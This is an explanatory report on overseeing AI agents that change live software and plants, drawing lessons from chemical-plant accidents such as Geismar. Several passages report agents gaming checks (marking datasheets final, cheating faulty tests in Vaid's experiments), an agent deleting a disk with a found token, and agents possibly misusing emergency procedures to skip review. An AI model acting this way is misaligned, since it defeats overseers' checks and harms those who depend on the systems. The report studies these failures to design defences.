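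The case against outside approval depends on noticing a bad change quickly and reversing it, so it applies poorly to plants where errors can have irreversible results, such as an explosion. Many plant modifications also can't be split into smaller changes, because part of a bypass is useless. The most similar software changes are the major ones in the FCA's data, which had a high failure rate. People at the firms blamed this on the changes' complexity and on being unable to break them into smaller parts.

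DORA also objects that board members may be too far from the work to understand it. At Nypro, though, the people closest to the work lacked the expertise. The point about batches does apply to plants to some extent, because a plant that saves up modifications for its next shutdown will restart with many of them at once, and a slow review could increase the number.

### Review by another AI

If people can't read 400 proposals a day, another AI could read them instead. In September 2026, the code-hosting service GitHub began letting its AI tool, Copilot, give approvals that count towards the number a project requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent.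 Together, these features appear to let Copilot write and approve a change without a person reading it, if administrators allow that.

Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, suggests that a team could let Copilot approve changes to documentation and test fixtures (the data and settings that automated tests use) and have people approve changes to payments and logins. However, errors in documentation and tests can also cause harm. An agent at Amazon drew bad advice from an old wiki, and a weakened test lets later mistakes through, as a raised alarm threshold does.

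The ammonia project let AI reviewers approve design changes without any engineer's approval, which most companies would not do. The reviewers recorded 93 problems in 26 sessions and sent work back 13 times. For example, they noticed that the designers had used heat-transfer figures for gases near atmospheric pressure in a part of the plant that runs at about 150 times that pressure. They also caught an agent that had marked datasheets as final so that an automated check would count them. Reviews and fixes accounted for about $60 of the $224 total cost of the design sessions.

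But the designers and reviewers were all the same model, so Schweidtmann does not consider them independent. Suppose the designer overlooks one hazard in ten. If the reviewer independently overlooks one in ten of those, only one hazard in 100 gets through, but if the reviewer has exactly the same blind spots, one in ten still does. The problems that the reviewers found suggest that they shared some of the designers' blind spots but not all. No independent engineer has reviewed the design, so the number of defects that both missed is unknown.

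Using a different model for the review would probably help, but only partly. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that several agents do not corroborate each other by repeating an interpretation of one logbook entry. Two different models can make the same mistake if they read the same outdated diagram, so a reviewer should get at least some of its facts from the live system.

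An AI reviewer might also go easy on other AIs. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get round the test, so an honest agent would either fail it or report it. In one of the 17 experiments, the reviewer ran on the same model as the agents whose code it judged, and it approved only one of 172 cheats.

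The reviewer was strict, but its rejections didn't stop the cheating. Each cheat appeared in a shared record, almost always labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw one later cheated too. Removing rejected proposals from the records that other agents read might help, but Vaid hasn't tested this.

A mistaken approval can lead other agents to cheat. When an automated check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. In a separate experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Telling agents the rules of acceptance also seems to encourage cheating. When agents working alone learned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 that weren't told. An agent that knows exactly what a reviewer looks for may do just enough to satisfy the reviewer,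 so Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests.

These results may not apply to every agent. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. The reviewer's job was probably also easier than it would be for a change to piping, because a trick to pass a test is fairly easy to see in the code, while a pipe that is too narrow for its flow looks like any other pipe.

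### Tying an approval to its conditions

Even a good approval can go out of date before the agent acts on it. If someone edits a proposal after Copilot has approved it, GitHub cancels the approval. But the system around the proposal can change as well. Du and colleagues, mostly at Argonne National Laboratory's X-ray facility, propose that an approval should name the target, the change and the conditions under which the approval stays valid, and that software should check all three again just before the agent acts. They add that a remembered approval must never authorise a later action. That misuse is a real danger with agents that keep notes from one job to the next.

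Take the cooling system with a main pump and a spare. At 9 a.m., a supervisor approves an agent's proposal to take the spare out of service for an inspection. The approval could read:

- Target: pump 2 on the reactor's cooling water supply.
- Change: switch it off, and disable its automatic start, for up to two hours.
- Conditions: pump 1 is running normally, the water is below 20°C, and the work starts before noon.

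At 10.20, pump 1 fails and pump 2 starts automatically. At 10.30, the agent is ready to begin. If the approval were only to "switch off pump 2", the agent would now cut off the reactor's cooling with valid approval. Because the approval includes conditions, the check fails and the agent has to request approval again.

An approval like this would also have stopped the deletion at PocketOS. If Amazon's peer-review rule covers an engineer's access but not each change the engineer's agent makes, it would close that gap too.

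It also matters which software does the checking. Du and colleagues suggest that the program running the agent should ask the person for approval, and that the service carrying out the command should enforce the conditions, so that another agent or script can't bypass them. One of their own tools, BAIT MCP, passes an agent's commands to the equipment at an experimental station. It has no approval step because its designers left that to the program running the agent. If that program doesn't ask anyone, the agent can move the equipment without review.

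The system behind BAIT MCP won't move anything while another operation is under way. But it can't detect a person adjusting a motor by hand or another program sending commands directly, so conditions could still change between the final check and the action. Du and colleagues therefore recommend a lock that lets only one person or program control a piece of equipment at a time, and that operators can override.

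These are design recommendations, and nobody has yet measured how many accidents they would prevent. They take much less time than human review, since software could recheck 400 approvals in seconds. But someone still has to choose the right conditions. If the supervisor forgets to write that pump 1 must be running, the check will pass even when pump 1 is off, and the reactor will lose its cooling.

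## Checking a change before and while it goes live

A reviewer who approves a proposal has seen only a plan. The fitters may build something different, or the training and procedures that the plan relies on may be recorded on a form but not exist. A PSSR can catch both problems because someone has to go and check what is actually in place. At a chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana, both the MOC and the PSSR missed the danger in a change that led to two deaths 12 years later.

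### The standby reboiler at Geismar

The plant belonged to the energy company Williams and made ethylene and propylene. This account follows the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), mainly its *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016). Two reboilers heated one of the plant's distillation columns. They were large heat exchangers in which hot water ran through tubes and boiled the liquid propane around them. In the original design, both reboilers ran all the time and no valves separated them from the column, so a relief valve on top of the column protected all three from excess pressure. But the water carried tar that slowly clogged the tubes, and staff had to stop the column to clean them.

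In early 2001, Williams fitted valves so that one reboiler could run while the other was kept clean on standby. The change was sensible, but closing the valves on the propane side of the standby reboiler also cut it off from the relief valve.

On 13 June 2013, the water flow through the working reboiler had dropped, and a supervisor went to find out why. The supervisor probably opened the hot-water valves on the standby reboiler, though the CSB couldn't establish the reason. That reboiler had been out of use for 16 months and supposedly held nitrogen, but liquid propane had got in, perhaps through a leaking valve. The propane expanded as it warmed and couldn't escape. About three minutes later the steel shell burst, at more than twice its maximum working pressure. The explosion and fire killed the supervisor and an operator, and 167 people reported injuries.

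Williams did the paperwork for the valves in the wrong order. A pre-startup safety review (PSSR) should confirm the management of change (MOC) review, but the PSSR took place on 1 February 2001 and the MOC review began on 2 March, when the plant was already running with the new valves. Managers approved the MOC on 6 April.

The PSSR form had 21 questions. Reviewers did not answer the ones about hazard analysis, operator training and whether the valves leading to the relief valve were sealed open. They answered "yes" to the question about procedures, although the only relevant procedure was a general one from 1996 that assumed the water and the process fluid were the other way round. Managers approved the form anyway.

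The management-of-change review was also flawed. Reviewers ticked boxes to indicate that the valves didn't need to be sealed open and that the change didn't need a formal hazard analysis. The Chemical Safety Board thinks they concentrated on the new valves, including their documents and inspections, and paid too little attention to the rest of the process. So the valves probably matched their design, but the design was wrong. Somebody could still have caught the mistake during a pre-startup safety review by following the pipe from the standby reboiler to the relief valve and finding a closed valve in between.

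A later change is a clearer example of one made ready only on paper. In 2006, a hazard analysis team noticed the danger and recommended locking open at least one valve on each reboiler. In January 2010, staff marked this "Complete", although they had put a car seal, a device that locks a valve in position, only on the reboiler in service. Nobody carried out an MOC or a PSSR for the seals. The next hazard analysis team, in 2011, relied on the record and listed seals on both reboilers as a safeguard. In 2012, a records coordinator noticed that the list of seals covered only the working reboiler, and added a note to the drawing to match the list. An outside engineer had also warned Williams in 2008 that the reboilers lacked protection, but the company thought the seals would solve the problem.

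Anyone who had checked the standby reboiler against the 2006 recommendation would have seen that its valves were shut. But the people who fitted the seal may have thought they were being sensible. The leader of the 2006 analysis believed that both reboilers ran at once, and the CSB says it would be unusual to seal a standby reboiler open to the process. A relief valve on each reboiler, which Williams installed after the accident, would have been harder to fit wrongly than a car seal and easier to check. It would also have been more dependable, since the industry guidance that the CSB cites assumes a relief valve fails one time in 100 when needed and a car seal one time in ten.

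### A sequence for an agent's change

Process-safety law does not set out a pre-startup safety review (PSSR) for changes an agent makes in seconds, so the sequence below is an inference that combines the purpose of a PSSR with methods software teams already use. Suppose an agent has approval to raise the memory limit of a payment service that runs on 200 servers.

| Step | Evidence it yields | How it can mislead |
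|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm which system the command will reach | The target is the one in the approval | A label such as "staging" may be wrong |
| 2. Query its state again | The conditions of the approval still hold | The reading may be old or the sensor faulty |
| 3. Do a dry run or a simulation | The command makes the intended edits, or the model predicts a good result | A dry run lists edits without their effects, and a simulation leaves things out |
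| 4. Apply the change to two servers | It works with real customers and data | The two servers may differ from the rest |
| 5. Measure, and compare with the other 198 | Errors and delays have not risen | Rare or slow faults don't show up yet |
| 6. Widen to 20 servers, then to all, or stop | It works under a heavier load | Some faults appear only when every server has changed |

The first step would have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, where the agent guessed which environment a disk belonged to. The check needs to test the connection as well as read its label. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a failure this test should catch. Claude models broke into real outside systems because test environments described to them as simulations were wrongly connected to the internet.

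In the second step, the agent or the software around it reads the live state again, because the records may be out of date. At Geismar, the records showed that the reboiler's shell was filled with nitrogen at about 50 pounds per square inch. The shell had no pressure gauge, but according to the CSB, one would have shown at least 124, a sign that propane had got in. A live reading can also be wrong, so the check should compare important values with a second instrument or a related measurement.

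### Letting a simulator check first

The third step has the most experimental evidence, all of it from simulated plants. In *From Detection to Action* (June 2026), Vyas, Gill and colleagues tested agents on two such plants, one with four connected tanks modelled on a laboratory rig in Hamburg and the other a stirred reactor with a cooling jacket. They introduced faults such as a leak, a weak pump or a cooling valve stuck nearly shut. One agent decided what state the plant should move to, and another chose the pumps, valves or settings to get it there. A simulator then tested the proposal. If the result broke a limit, software rejected the proposal, gave the agents the reason and let them try again.

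GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, succeeded in all 60 runs on the tanks and 28 of 30 on the reactor. The even older GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 51 of the tank runs and 23 of the reactor runs. The 60 tank runs apparently include ten with no fault. The average run took between 33 and 52 seconds, depending on the model and the plant.

The simulator's rejections helped GPT-4.1-mini much more than GPT-4o-mini. When the cooling valve was stuck, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two corrections per run but succeeded in all ten runs. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four runs, none of which involved a rejected proposal. After a check blocks a bad action, success still depends on the agent proposing a good one.

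The November 2026 experiment was larger and compared several kinds of check. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and purifies it in a distillation column. It ran 20 scenarios with up to three faults each. Agents could change target values, adjust the feed rate or start a spare pump, but they couldn't override the plant's automatic protections. Without an agent, those protections or some other failure stopped the plant in 18 of the 20.

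The checks included a simulator that looked 30 minutes ahead, a set of rules based on the pass-or-fail checks of Misra and colleagues, and a "judge". The judge was a second call to the same model that had made the proposal, so it provided little independent review. The table gives the number of scenarios in which the plant stopped. In the first column of results, the agent could act again every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the other two columns, it acted mainly when a new alarm or fault appeared.

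| Check before each action | GPT-5 nano, every five minutes | GPT-5 nano, on new events | Llama 3.2 3B, on new events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Judge | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Simulator | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Rules and simulator | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Two other small models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, had seven stops with no check and the same number with almost every check. Each scenario ran only once per combination, so a difference between five and seven could easily be due to chance. The checks seem to have helped most when the agent was weak or could intervene repeatedly. The judge let through some proposals that led to stops and blocked others that might have saved the plant.

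In one scenario, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column leaked. Without a simulator check, the agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster, and the plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began. It would have run for about 36 minutes with no agent. When the simulator checked the proposals first, the plant cut its feed and raised a temperature setting instead, and enough liquid stayed in the drum until the leak ended.

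The simulator also required a full recovery within half an hour, so it accepted the first proposal in only 3% of decisions when the agent acted every five minutes. If nothing passed, the simulator could still choose the best partial remedy. The rules mostly rejected proposals for errors in their records, such as a missing procedural step or a reference to evidence that wasn't there. In a separate test, the rules blocked 12 of 20 proposals written to be unacceptable. As at Geismar, a complete form is only weak evidence that an action is safe.

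The results don't account for the time these checks take, because Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the agent and the checks worked. Average decision times ranged from 8 seconds to 6.75 minutes, and the longest was for Mistral 7B with the simulator. In the scenario where the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, the plant stopped after about seven minutes, so on a real plant Mistral 7B's decision might have come too late. A faster model would shorten only part of the delay. For GPT-5 nano, running the simulations took 117 of the 147 minutes that it and the simulator spent on decisions.

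A bigger problem is that the simulator was a perfect copy of the plant it was protecting. It had the true state of every tank and pipe, whereas a model of a real plant has errors and real sensors can drift. A simulator also covers only the faults somebody has put into it. At Geismar, opening the hot-water valves would probably have passed a check in a simulation that assumed the standby reboiler held nitrogen.

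Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) suggest a partial remedy in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*. Quick rule checks catch a proposal that names a nonexistent pump, and a simulation catches a temperature target that the cooling can't reach. For slow changes, they recommend also comparing the plant's behavior with the simulator's prediction. If the two diverge, the prediction that justified the change was wrong, and the agent should stop even if the plant is still within its limits.

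### Why small settings need a staged rollout

Many software companies release new code to a few servers first but send settings changes everywhere at once, since settings look minor and are sometimes urgent. This practice caused two large outages in late 2025 at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. No AI agent made either of the changes involved, but an agent might make small edits like these many times a day.

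The first outage began with a change to permissions in a database. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a program queried this database every five minutes to build a file that helps Cloudflare recognise bots. The new permissions made more tables visible, so the query returned duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that read it had a limit of 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, and the software crashed on machines across the network.

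Cloudflare had been applying the permissions change gradually, to one part of the database after another. But the file went to every machine within minutes, so the staged rollout protected only the database. It also made the fault harder to find, because whether a new file was good depended on which part of the database had answered the query, and the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Errors started at 11.28, and the main recovery came three hours later, although Cloudflare (2025) afterwards put the length of the failure at about two hours and ten minutes.

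The second outage came on 5 December, while Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a newly disclosed security flaw. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were raising the amount of each web request that the firewall could inspect from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte, and were doing so gradually. They noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool then and it didn't affect customers, so the engineers turned it off, using a system that reaches every server within seconds.

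Turning it off triggered an error that had been in the code for years. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors for around 25 minutes. The engineers had followed a standard procedure that had worked several times before but had never been used on a rule of this type. In ITIL's terms, this was very close to a standard change, and a reviewer would probably have approved it without much thought.

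If Cloudflare had first turned off the tool on servers handling 1% of its traffic, about 0.28% of the traffic would have failed instead of 28%. Automatic alerts went off within three minutes of the actual change. The problem might have been harder to detect on a small group of servers, but waiting ten minutes and comparing them with the other servers would probably have revealed it.

Cloudflare reasonably updates its bot file every few minutes, because attackers keep changing their methods and a slow rollout gives them more time. But some checks take almost no time. A program could have counted the entries in the new file and refused to send it if there were more than 200. Cloudflare has since built a system called Snapstone, which by default releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them if necessary. Cloudflare says the work that would have prevented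 both outages is now complete.

An operator of AI agents could apply the same default to both the edit and whatever it produces. If an agent edits one template that 200 servers read, the edit can't be divided, so the operator needs to have the servers start using the new version in stages.

### When to widen and when to stop

A small trial can miss a fault by chance. Suppose a change makes one request in 1,000 fail. If the first two servers handle 500 requests, there is a 61% chance that none of them fails. After 3,000 requests, the chance of seeing no failure falls to 5%. A busy service reaches 3,000 requests in seconds, but a payroll system may take until the end of the month to do so. The operator should therefore base the length of the trial on the number of requests as well as on elapsed time.

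Some faults also take time to develop, however many requests the trial covers. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help to run online services, gives the example of a payment service whose new version never clears its temporary memory. The memory fills up, payments slow down, and customers' repeated attempts add to the load. A restart makes the service fast again for a while but doesn't fix the fault. In Microsoft's example of its own agent, a restart brought memory use down, as an earlier one had in January. A reading taken a few minutes after a restart can't show whether the memory will fill up again.

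Zhao and colleagues count an incident as over only when the service meets its targets again and any backlog in other services has returned to an acceptable level. In one scenario at the acetone plant, an unchecked agent responded to a faulty gas vent by repeatedly lowering the feed rate and adjusting the pressure. These adjustments upset the balance of liquid in the column, and the plant stopped about 50 minutes after the vent had recovered.

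The operator should decide what result will stop the trial before it starts, for example an error rate twice that of the unchanged servers. Otherwise it is tempting to explain away a bad reading when the work is nearly done. Software should also treat a missing measurement as a reason to stop, since the change may have broken the monitoring.

Unlike a group of 200 servers, a reactor can't be changed one part at a time, but an operator can sometimes make the change in smaller steps, such as raising a temperature by one degree and waiting before raising it again. This wouldn't have worked for the bypass at Flixborough or the valves at Geismar. When a change has to be made all at once, the checks before start-up matter more because no small trial will reveal a mistake.

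### Keeping the agent from marking its own work

An agent can write a change, write and run its tests, and report that they passed. If the agent misunderstood something when it wrote the change, the tests will be based on the same misunderstanding. For example, an agent that deletes a disk because it wrongly believes the disk belongs to the test environment will probably check only whether the test environment still works.

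Agents also cheat, as some did in Vaid's experiments, and even a low rate adds up. If a company's agents make 400 changes a day and cheat on the tests for 1% of them, the company gets four dishonest test results a day.

Choosing a more honest model clearly helps, but even four cases of dishonesty a day are too many if nobody can identify them. The agent can still suggest tests, since it may be best able to identify the fragile parts of the change. Somebody else should decide which tests count, and software that the agent can't edit should run them under a separate account. Some of the tests should stay hidden from the agent, as Vaid recommends. The measurements should come from the service's own monitoring, not the agent's summary.

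None of this works if the separate checker doesn't look at what was changed. At Geismar, people other than the fitters filled in the forms, and managers approved one with blanks in it. Software can reject a form with blanks, but it can't easily verify that the person who ticked "yes" went to see the valve.

### How little evidence there is on agents with write access

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 22 AI systems for running online services and sorted them by the abilities researchers had tested. Fourteen gave advice that a person then carried out. Six could investigate by themselves but could only read data. The other two could make changes, but only within a restricted set of tools or transactions.

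The survey also grades the evidence for each system, from tests on prepared data, through replays of past incidents and use by real staff, to a controlled comparison in live operation that measures both recovery and harm. Only such a comparison can show that an agent improves outcomes, and neither of the two systems with write access had one. One had a user study, and the other had tests in interactive simulations. So the evidence is weaker for agents with more authority, whereas a plant manager would want it to be stronger. The survey covers research up to August 2026 and excludes pure marketing claims, so it may miss commercial agents that already make changes but have no proper published evaluation.

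Zhao and colleagues want every change to a live service to pass through a single gate, where the operator authorizes it. They also want read access kept separate from write access, and a record of what the agent observed, suspected, did and checked afterwards. The agent has to identify the right level of the system for each action, since restarting one copy of a program is very different from restarting the machine it shares with others. These requirements closely match the first, second and fifth steps of the sequence above. They come from the survey's analysis of how such systems work, and nobody has yet measured how many outages they prevent.

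The evidence from the acetone plant would rank near the bottom of the same scale, because both the faults and the equipment were simulated. An operator with a staged rollout could collect better evidence with fairly little extra work. It could randomly assign some routine incidents to the agent and the rest to engineers, test both groups' changes on the same trial servers, and compare how often each group's rollouts had to be stopped.

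## Temporary changes, emergency changes and undoing a change

Stopping a rollout does little good if nobody can undo the change. Chemical plants have this problem with temporary changes, which people intend to remove but often leave in place.

### Three years of temporary tubing

AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2012), a one-page bulletin for plant workers, described a plant where a filter in front of a pump kept plugging. Staff wanted to read the pressure there from the control panel as well as at the pump. They were in a hurry and regarded the job as temporary. They ran tubing from the existing gauge's connection to a pressure transmitter, without an MOC review and without following the design codes. About three years later the tubing ruptured, and combustible material at 360°C leaked out, caught fire and destroyed the plant.

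The pump had been shaking the tubing, and a gauge at the end of it swung back and forth. Staff had since fixed the plugging and no longer needed the transmitter, but they hadn't removed it. AIChE suspects that people had forgotten it.

A temporary change needs as strict a review as a permanent one because it can fail on its first day. The Flixborough bypass lasted only two months. A temporary change may even deserve more scrutiny, since people tend to build it quickly from whatever is at hand.

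For a temporary change, AIChE recommends adding an expiration date and a second MOC review for the removal. The second review matters because removal can create new hazards. Taking off the tubing would have left an open connection on a hot line, which somebody would have had to close with a fitting of the right strength. After the removal, somebody should compare the equipment with the baseline to confirm that it is back in its original state.

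Clarke (2019), in *Common Failures in Management of Change*, draws on nearly 25 years of inspecting plants for insurers and reports that most sites limit temporary changes to about 30 days. Some permit one or two extensions, each with its own risk assessment and approval, and Clarke regards a change still in place after three months as permanent. Staff often described a hose as temporary when it had been in place for several months.

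An expiry date on a temporary change achieves little unless someone enforces it. AIChE's *Manage Temporary Changes Including Clamps* describes a company that consulted the right experts and approved a clamp on a leaking pipe for six months. Two years later the clamp began to leak, and nobody had reviewed it since its approval. Limits on how long a part may stay in service can be missed in the same way. According to Chemical Processing, staff at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, were supposed to replace a particular hose every month, but it had been in service for seven months when it burst in January 2010 and killed an operator.

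The clamp stayed in place because it worked, and once a leak stops, nobody presses for the permanent repair and the people who remember the deadline move on to other jobs. AIChE suggests entering a work order for the permanent repair so it appears in the maintenance department's plans. The temporary change also needs a named owner who has to remove it or ask for an extension. If an agent made the change, the owner should be a person or a team, because the agent's session may end minutes later.

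### Settings that expire and devices that revert

Software can enforce a deadline more reliably than a work order can. An expiring setting could work like this:

1. Before the change, the system records the current value, the reason for changing it and the owner.
2. The agent submits the new value together with an expiry time.
3. The system that holds the setting runs the timer, so the deadline still applies if the agent crashes.
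4. Shortly before the deadline, the owner gets a warning and can remove the change, request an extension or propose making it permanent.
5. At the deadline, the system restores the old value and checks that the live service is using it.

Permissions are well suited to automatic expiry. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes giving each of an agent's permissions its own time to live. The token that the agent found at PocketOS would have been harmless if it had expired after the founder finished setting up web domains. However, expiry only prevents further actions and doesn't reverse what the agent has already done.

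Network engineers use a much shorter timer for a different problem. An agent that edits the firewall rules on a remote router can accidentally block its own connection, and it then can't send a correction over that connection. To guard against this, the agent has the router apply the new rules provisionally. The router keeps the old rules and starts a timer. If a confirmation arrives in time, the new rules stay. Otherwise, the router automatically restores the old ones. NETCONF, an internet standard for configuring network equipment, sets the timer to ten minutes by default.

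An agent that confirms a change as soon as it reconnects to the router has tested only its own access. Customers may still be unable to reach the website behind the router, so the confirmation should depend on a test of the traffic that matters, preferably run from another location.

Automatic reversal can cause an outage. Suppose an agent raises a database's limit from 200 connections to 400 for 24 hours. Six hours later, another team adds servers, and the service now uses 320 connections. When the old limit returns, 120 of them fail. Reversal could also cancel an approved change, such as an engineer's decision to raise the limit permanently to 500. Software can catch both problems if, just before reverting, it checks that nobody else has altered the setting and that current use would fit within the old value.

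In a plant, a temporary change may have become a protection, like the hoses Clarke mentions that spray cooling water on heat exchangers in hot weather. A timer that shut off the water on the hottest afternoon of the year would be worse than no timer. For a change like that, the timer should alert the owner, who can then decide what to do. Automatically reversing a router change after ten minutes is safer than doing so after 30 days because other people have had little time to build on the change.

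### What an emergency can shorten

Clarke points out that staff on a night shift may avoid the procedure altogether if every MOC form needs the plant manager's signature. A workable procedure lets someone else approve an emergency change and defers the rest. It should state who can approve changes outside working hours, how they assess the risk, and which changes they can't authorise at all. The site then returns to its normal approval process within a set period, usually 24 hours.

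Some work, such as collecting the remaining signatures, correcting drawings and writing up the full technical basis, can wait until the danger has passed. Other steps have to happen before the change, even if they take only a few minutes. Somebody competent has to ask what the change could make worse, somebody has to check the equipment's current state, and anyone not needed nearby has to leave. Staff should also write down what they changed, or nobody will be able to review or undo it the next day. An agent can write this record in seconds, so it has no reason to postpone it.

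Somebody also has to confirm that there is an emergency. The Chemical Safety Board found that there was no emergency at Equilon, where the drum could have been left for weeks. An agent shouldn't make this decision alone, because it would be loosening its own review. A measured condition, such as a reactor above its temperature limit, would be a better trigger than the agent's own judgment.

The later review should decide whether to keep, replace or remove the change, and whether waiting would have been more dangerous. Clarke recommends tracking the number of emergency changes and of overdue temporary ones. If a team's engineers used to declare three emergencies a month and its agents declare 30, either the service is deteriorating or the agents are using the short procedure to avoid the long one.

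### AI models managing a plant in trouble

Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, tested whether language models could do the control-room operator's job when a plant leaves its normal range. The tests used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation based on a real chemical process. Each configuration ran each of 13 scenarios three times, for up to 48 simulated hours.

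In five scenarios, the plant's basic controls were sufficient and the right response was to do nothing. In another five, a disturbance would raise the reactor's pressure until an automatic trip stopped the plant. In the other three, the plant had to switch to a different product grade, which the basic controls couldn't do.

The software called the model at regular intervals and when a new alarm sounded. The model could adjust target values within limits, switch on protective controls engineers had already designed, run an approved procedure, do nothing or order a shutdown. It could not move valves directly. A separate program checked each proposal against fixed limits and, for most kinds of action, against a simulation.

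| What controlled the plant | Runs kept within safety limits (of 39) | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Basic controls alone | 24 | None |
| Advanced controls designed for this plant | 39 | None |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | $0.07 |

These are strong results for general-purpose models with no training on the plant, but they were due in large part to the protective controls. A simple table of rules with the same information and controls also kept the plant within its limits. The models were much better than the rules at finding the cause. Sonnet-5 at high effort chose the right diagnosis from a list of 12 at some point in all 15 dangerous runs, while the rules did so in two. Better diagnosis could matter in an emergency that no control was designed for,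 but the experiment included no such emergency.

The models also intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no action. In 41 of these the intervention did no lasting harm, but in the other, GLM-5.2 tripped a plant that would have recovered on its own. In all three failed runs, every action had passed the checks. When Alhazmi removed the checks, Sonnet-5 at high effort still succeeded every time. That doesn't show that a weaker model could do without them, and GLM-5.2 had 27 proposals rejected.

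This study counted an orderly shutdown as a failure. Alhazmi argues that a chemical plant can't stop without consequences, as a driverless train can, because a shutdown loses production and accidents concentrate in stopping and restarting. Flixborough exploded during a start-up. However, continuing to run can be worse. In 2012, a corroded pipe at a Chevron refinery leaked and caught fire, and more than 15,000 residents sought medical treatment. The Chemical Safety Board's chair said the company should have shut the unit down as soon as anyone saw the leak, according to ISHN's *CSB releases technical report on Chevron 2012 pipe rupture and fire*. No model in the experiment ordered a shutdown, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would recognise a plant that has to stop.

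### How rollback works

To undo a change, software needs a record of the earlier state and a way to restore it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud services, makes this fairly easy. It stores a description of the intended state of each part of a service, and its controllers keep adjusting the live service to match, so restoring the earlier description restores much of the earlier service.

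The order in which an agent undoes several changes can matter. Suppose it increases a service from three servers to five, and then from five to eight. Undoing the second change first takes the service back to five servers and then to three. Undoing the first change first sets it to three and then to five, which is wrong because it started with three.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system of AI agents for repairing cloud services around this kind of undo. Two of its agents, for detecting and diagnosing faults, can only read. A third carries out repairs, and a fourth undoes failed ones, starting with the latest action. The system gives the state of the service a severity score:

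severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive, and a total outage has infinite severity. Before each repair, the system saves the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and recalculates the score. If the score is no higher than before, the repair stays. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the saved state.

This guarantees that, between repairs, the severity score never exceeds its value when the system first detected the fault, a property called transactional no-regression. The proof is that no step leaves the score higher than before: reading changes nothing, a repair that stays does not raise the score, and a failed repair returns the service to exactly where it started.

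The guarantee applies only between repairs. In one worked example, installing a faulty version of some software raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, before the undo returns it to 15. Chen and colleagues call the values in between hidden, meaning hidden from the other agents, but customers would experience all of them.

The score also covers only what somebody chose to count. Deleting a backup doesn't change the score, and switching off a noisy alarm could even improve it.

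The design rests on three assumptions:

- **One writer at a time.** Only one agent can change the service during a repair. A lock enforces this among the system's own agents, but an engineer or another program could still make a change.
- **Faithful undo.** Reversal restores the saved state exactly. The system tries to block commands it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to backup storage when the agent asks to delete it.
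- **Bounded risk.** Each repair has at most 20 commands. This limits how long a repair can go on, but not how much damage a single command can do, and the proof never uses it.

The system repaired nine of 13 simulated cloud failures in the AIOpsLab benchmark, compared with six for the best competing agent. It repaired nine of 18 in ITBench, a similar benchmark whose own agent had a success rate of 9.2%. These results used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they are weak evidence of how often a current agent would succeed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that in eight of the ITBench problems, restarting the failed components removed the artificial fault, though a restart may not fix a real one.

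Comparing versions of the system is more informative. The system repaired two of the 13 AIOpsLab failures with one attempt per problem, three when it could try again without first undoing the failed attempt, and nine when it could try again with undo. Failed repairs apparently made the next attempt harder, as they probably would for a person. But a repair that lost a customer's data could still pass on either benchmark, because according to *Incident-Arena* (2026), AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench accepts one if the alert clears.

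### Effects that rollback can't reach

In the planning theory that *POLAR* (2026) summarises, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. Many of the actions people care about most don't meet this definition.

| Effect | What remains after the settings are back | Possible compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | The data is still missing, unless a copy survives | Rebuild it from other records |
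| Sent message | People have read it and may have acted on it | Send a correction |
| Overheated reactor | Heat, unwanted products, perhaps a cracked vessel | Cool it, inspect it, repair it |

Faithful undo fails in all three cases. Restoring data from a copy can destroy newer data. If an online shop takes 50 orders a minute and restores a copy made 20 minutes earlier, it loses 1,000 orders unless it has recorded them elsewhere. Customers also write to the shop's data, so the assumption of a single writer fails unless the shop closes during the repair. Limiting the number of commands doesn't bound the risk in a reactor, because a reaction can keep heating up after the last command.

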